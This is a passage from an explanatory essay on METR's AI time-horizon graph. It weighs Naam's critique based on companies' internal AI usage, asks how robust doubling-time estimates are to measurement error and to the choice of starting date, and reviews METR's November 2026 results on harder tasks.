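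In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) raises a more fundamental objection, that automatically scored tests favor neat, well-defined tasks over messy real work. He compares estimated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those ratios don't show that METR measured its own tasks badly. Naam's comparison uses horizons that analysts derived from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so errors in that conversion could explain part of the gap. The internal figures also cover different work from METR's tasks. For example, if more than 20% of the requests at a given length are impossible, no model can reach 80% success on them.

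METR says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do 8 hours of an experienced professional's work. Its tasks need little background knowledge and have clear measures of success, and models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, which is consistent with a gap of 33 or 41 times.

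Naam's comparison is therefore a strong reason not to use the graph to predict what AI can do in an ordinary job. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's graph predict, which would be more damaging to forecasts if it held up. The data cover only a few months at one company, but forecasters who expect the software trend to continue in real work need to explain the slower growth.

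The evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, though the horizons differed. But according to Nguyen and Fithian, METR also found that the time humans take on a task was a poor predictor of AI success in video understanding, and another research group found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon has little meaning where human time doesn't predict AI success.

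### Why the trend is more robust than the figures

An error that lowers every model's horizon by the same proportion doesn't change the doubling time. If every model's true horizon is 40% lower than the published one, the slope of the trend stays the same, but models reach any given horizon later. With a doubling time of 131 days, the delay is about 97 days (131 × log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 97).

A large error in only the newest models' horizons moderately changes the estimated rate of progress. For example, if measured horizons grow 64-fold in two years, they double six times, or once every 4 months. If the last model's true horizon is 36% lower than measured, growth was 41-fold and the doubling time is about 4.5 months.

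The choice of starting date has a much larger effect than most of these corrections:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

These are METR's estimates from January 2026. All three show rapid exponential growth, but extending them by a year gives very different forecasts. The differences may reflect a real acceleration, so using the longest period isn't necessarily the safest choice.

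In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. It includes a section of robustness checks and appendices on estimating difficulty and testing the time-horizon fit.

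The new tasks address the shortage of long ones, but they make it risky to compare the 27 hours directly with Opus 4.6's 12 hours on the old suite. In January, changing the suite alone moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Results from the same version of the test give a more reliable measure of progress between two models.

If the 27-hour figure were twice as high as it should be, the best public model would have a horizon of 13.5 hours. That error would matter to someone deciding whether to give the model a 20-hour task. But if the new doubling time held, models would reach 27 hours only 3.6 months later.
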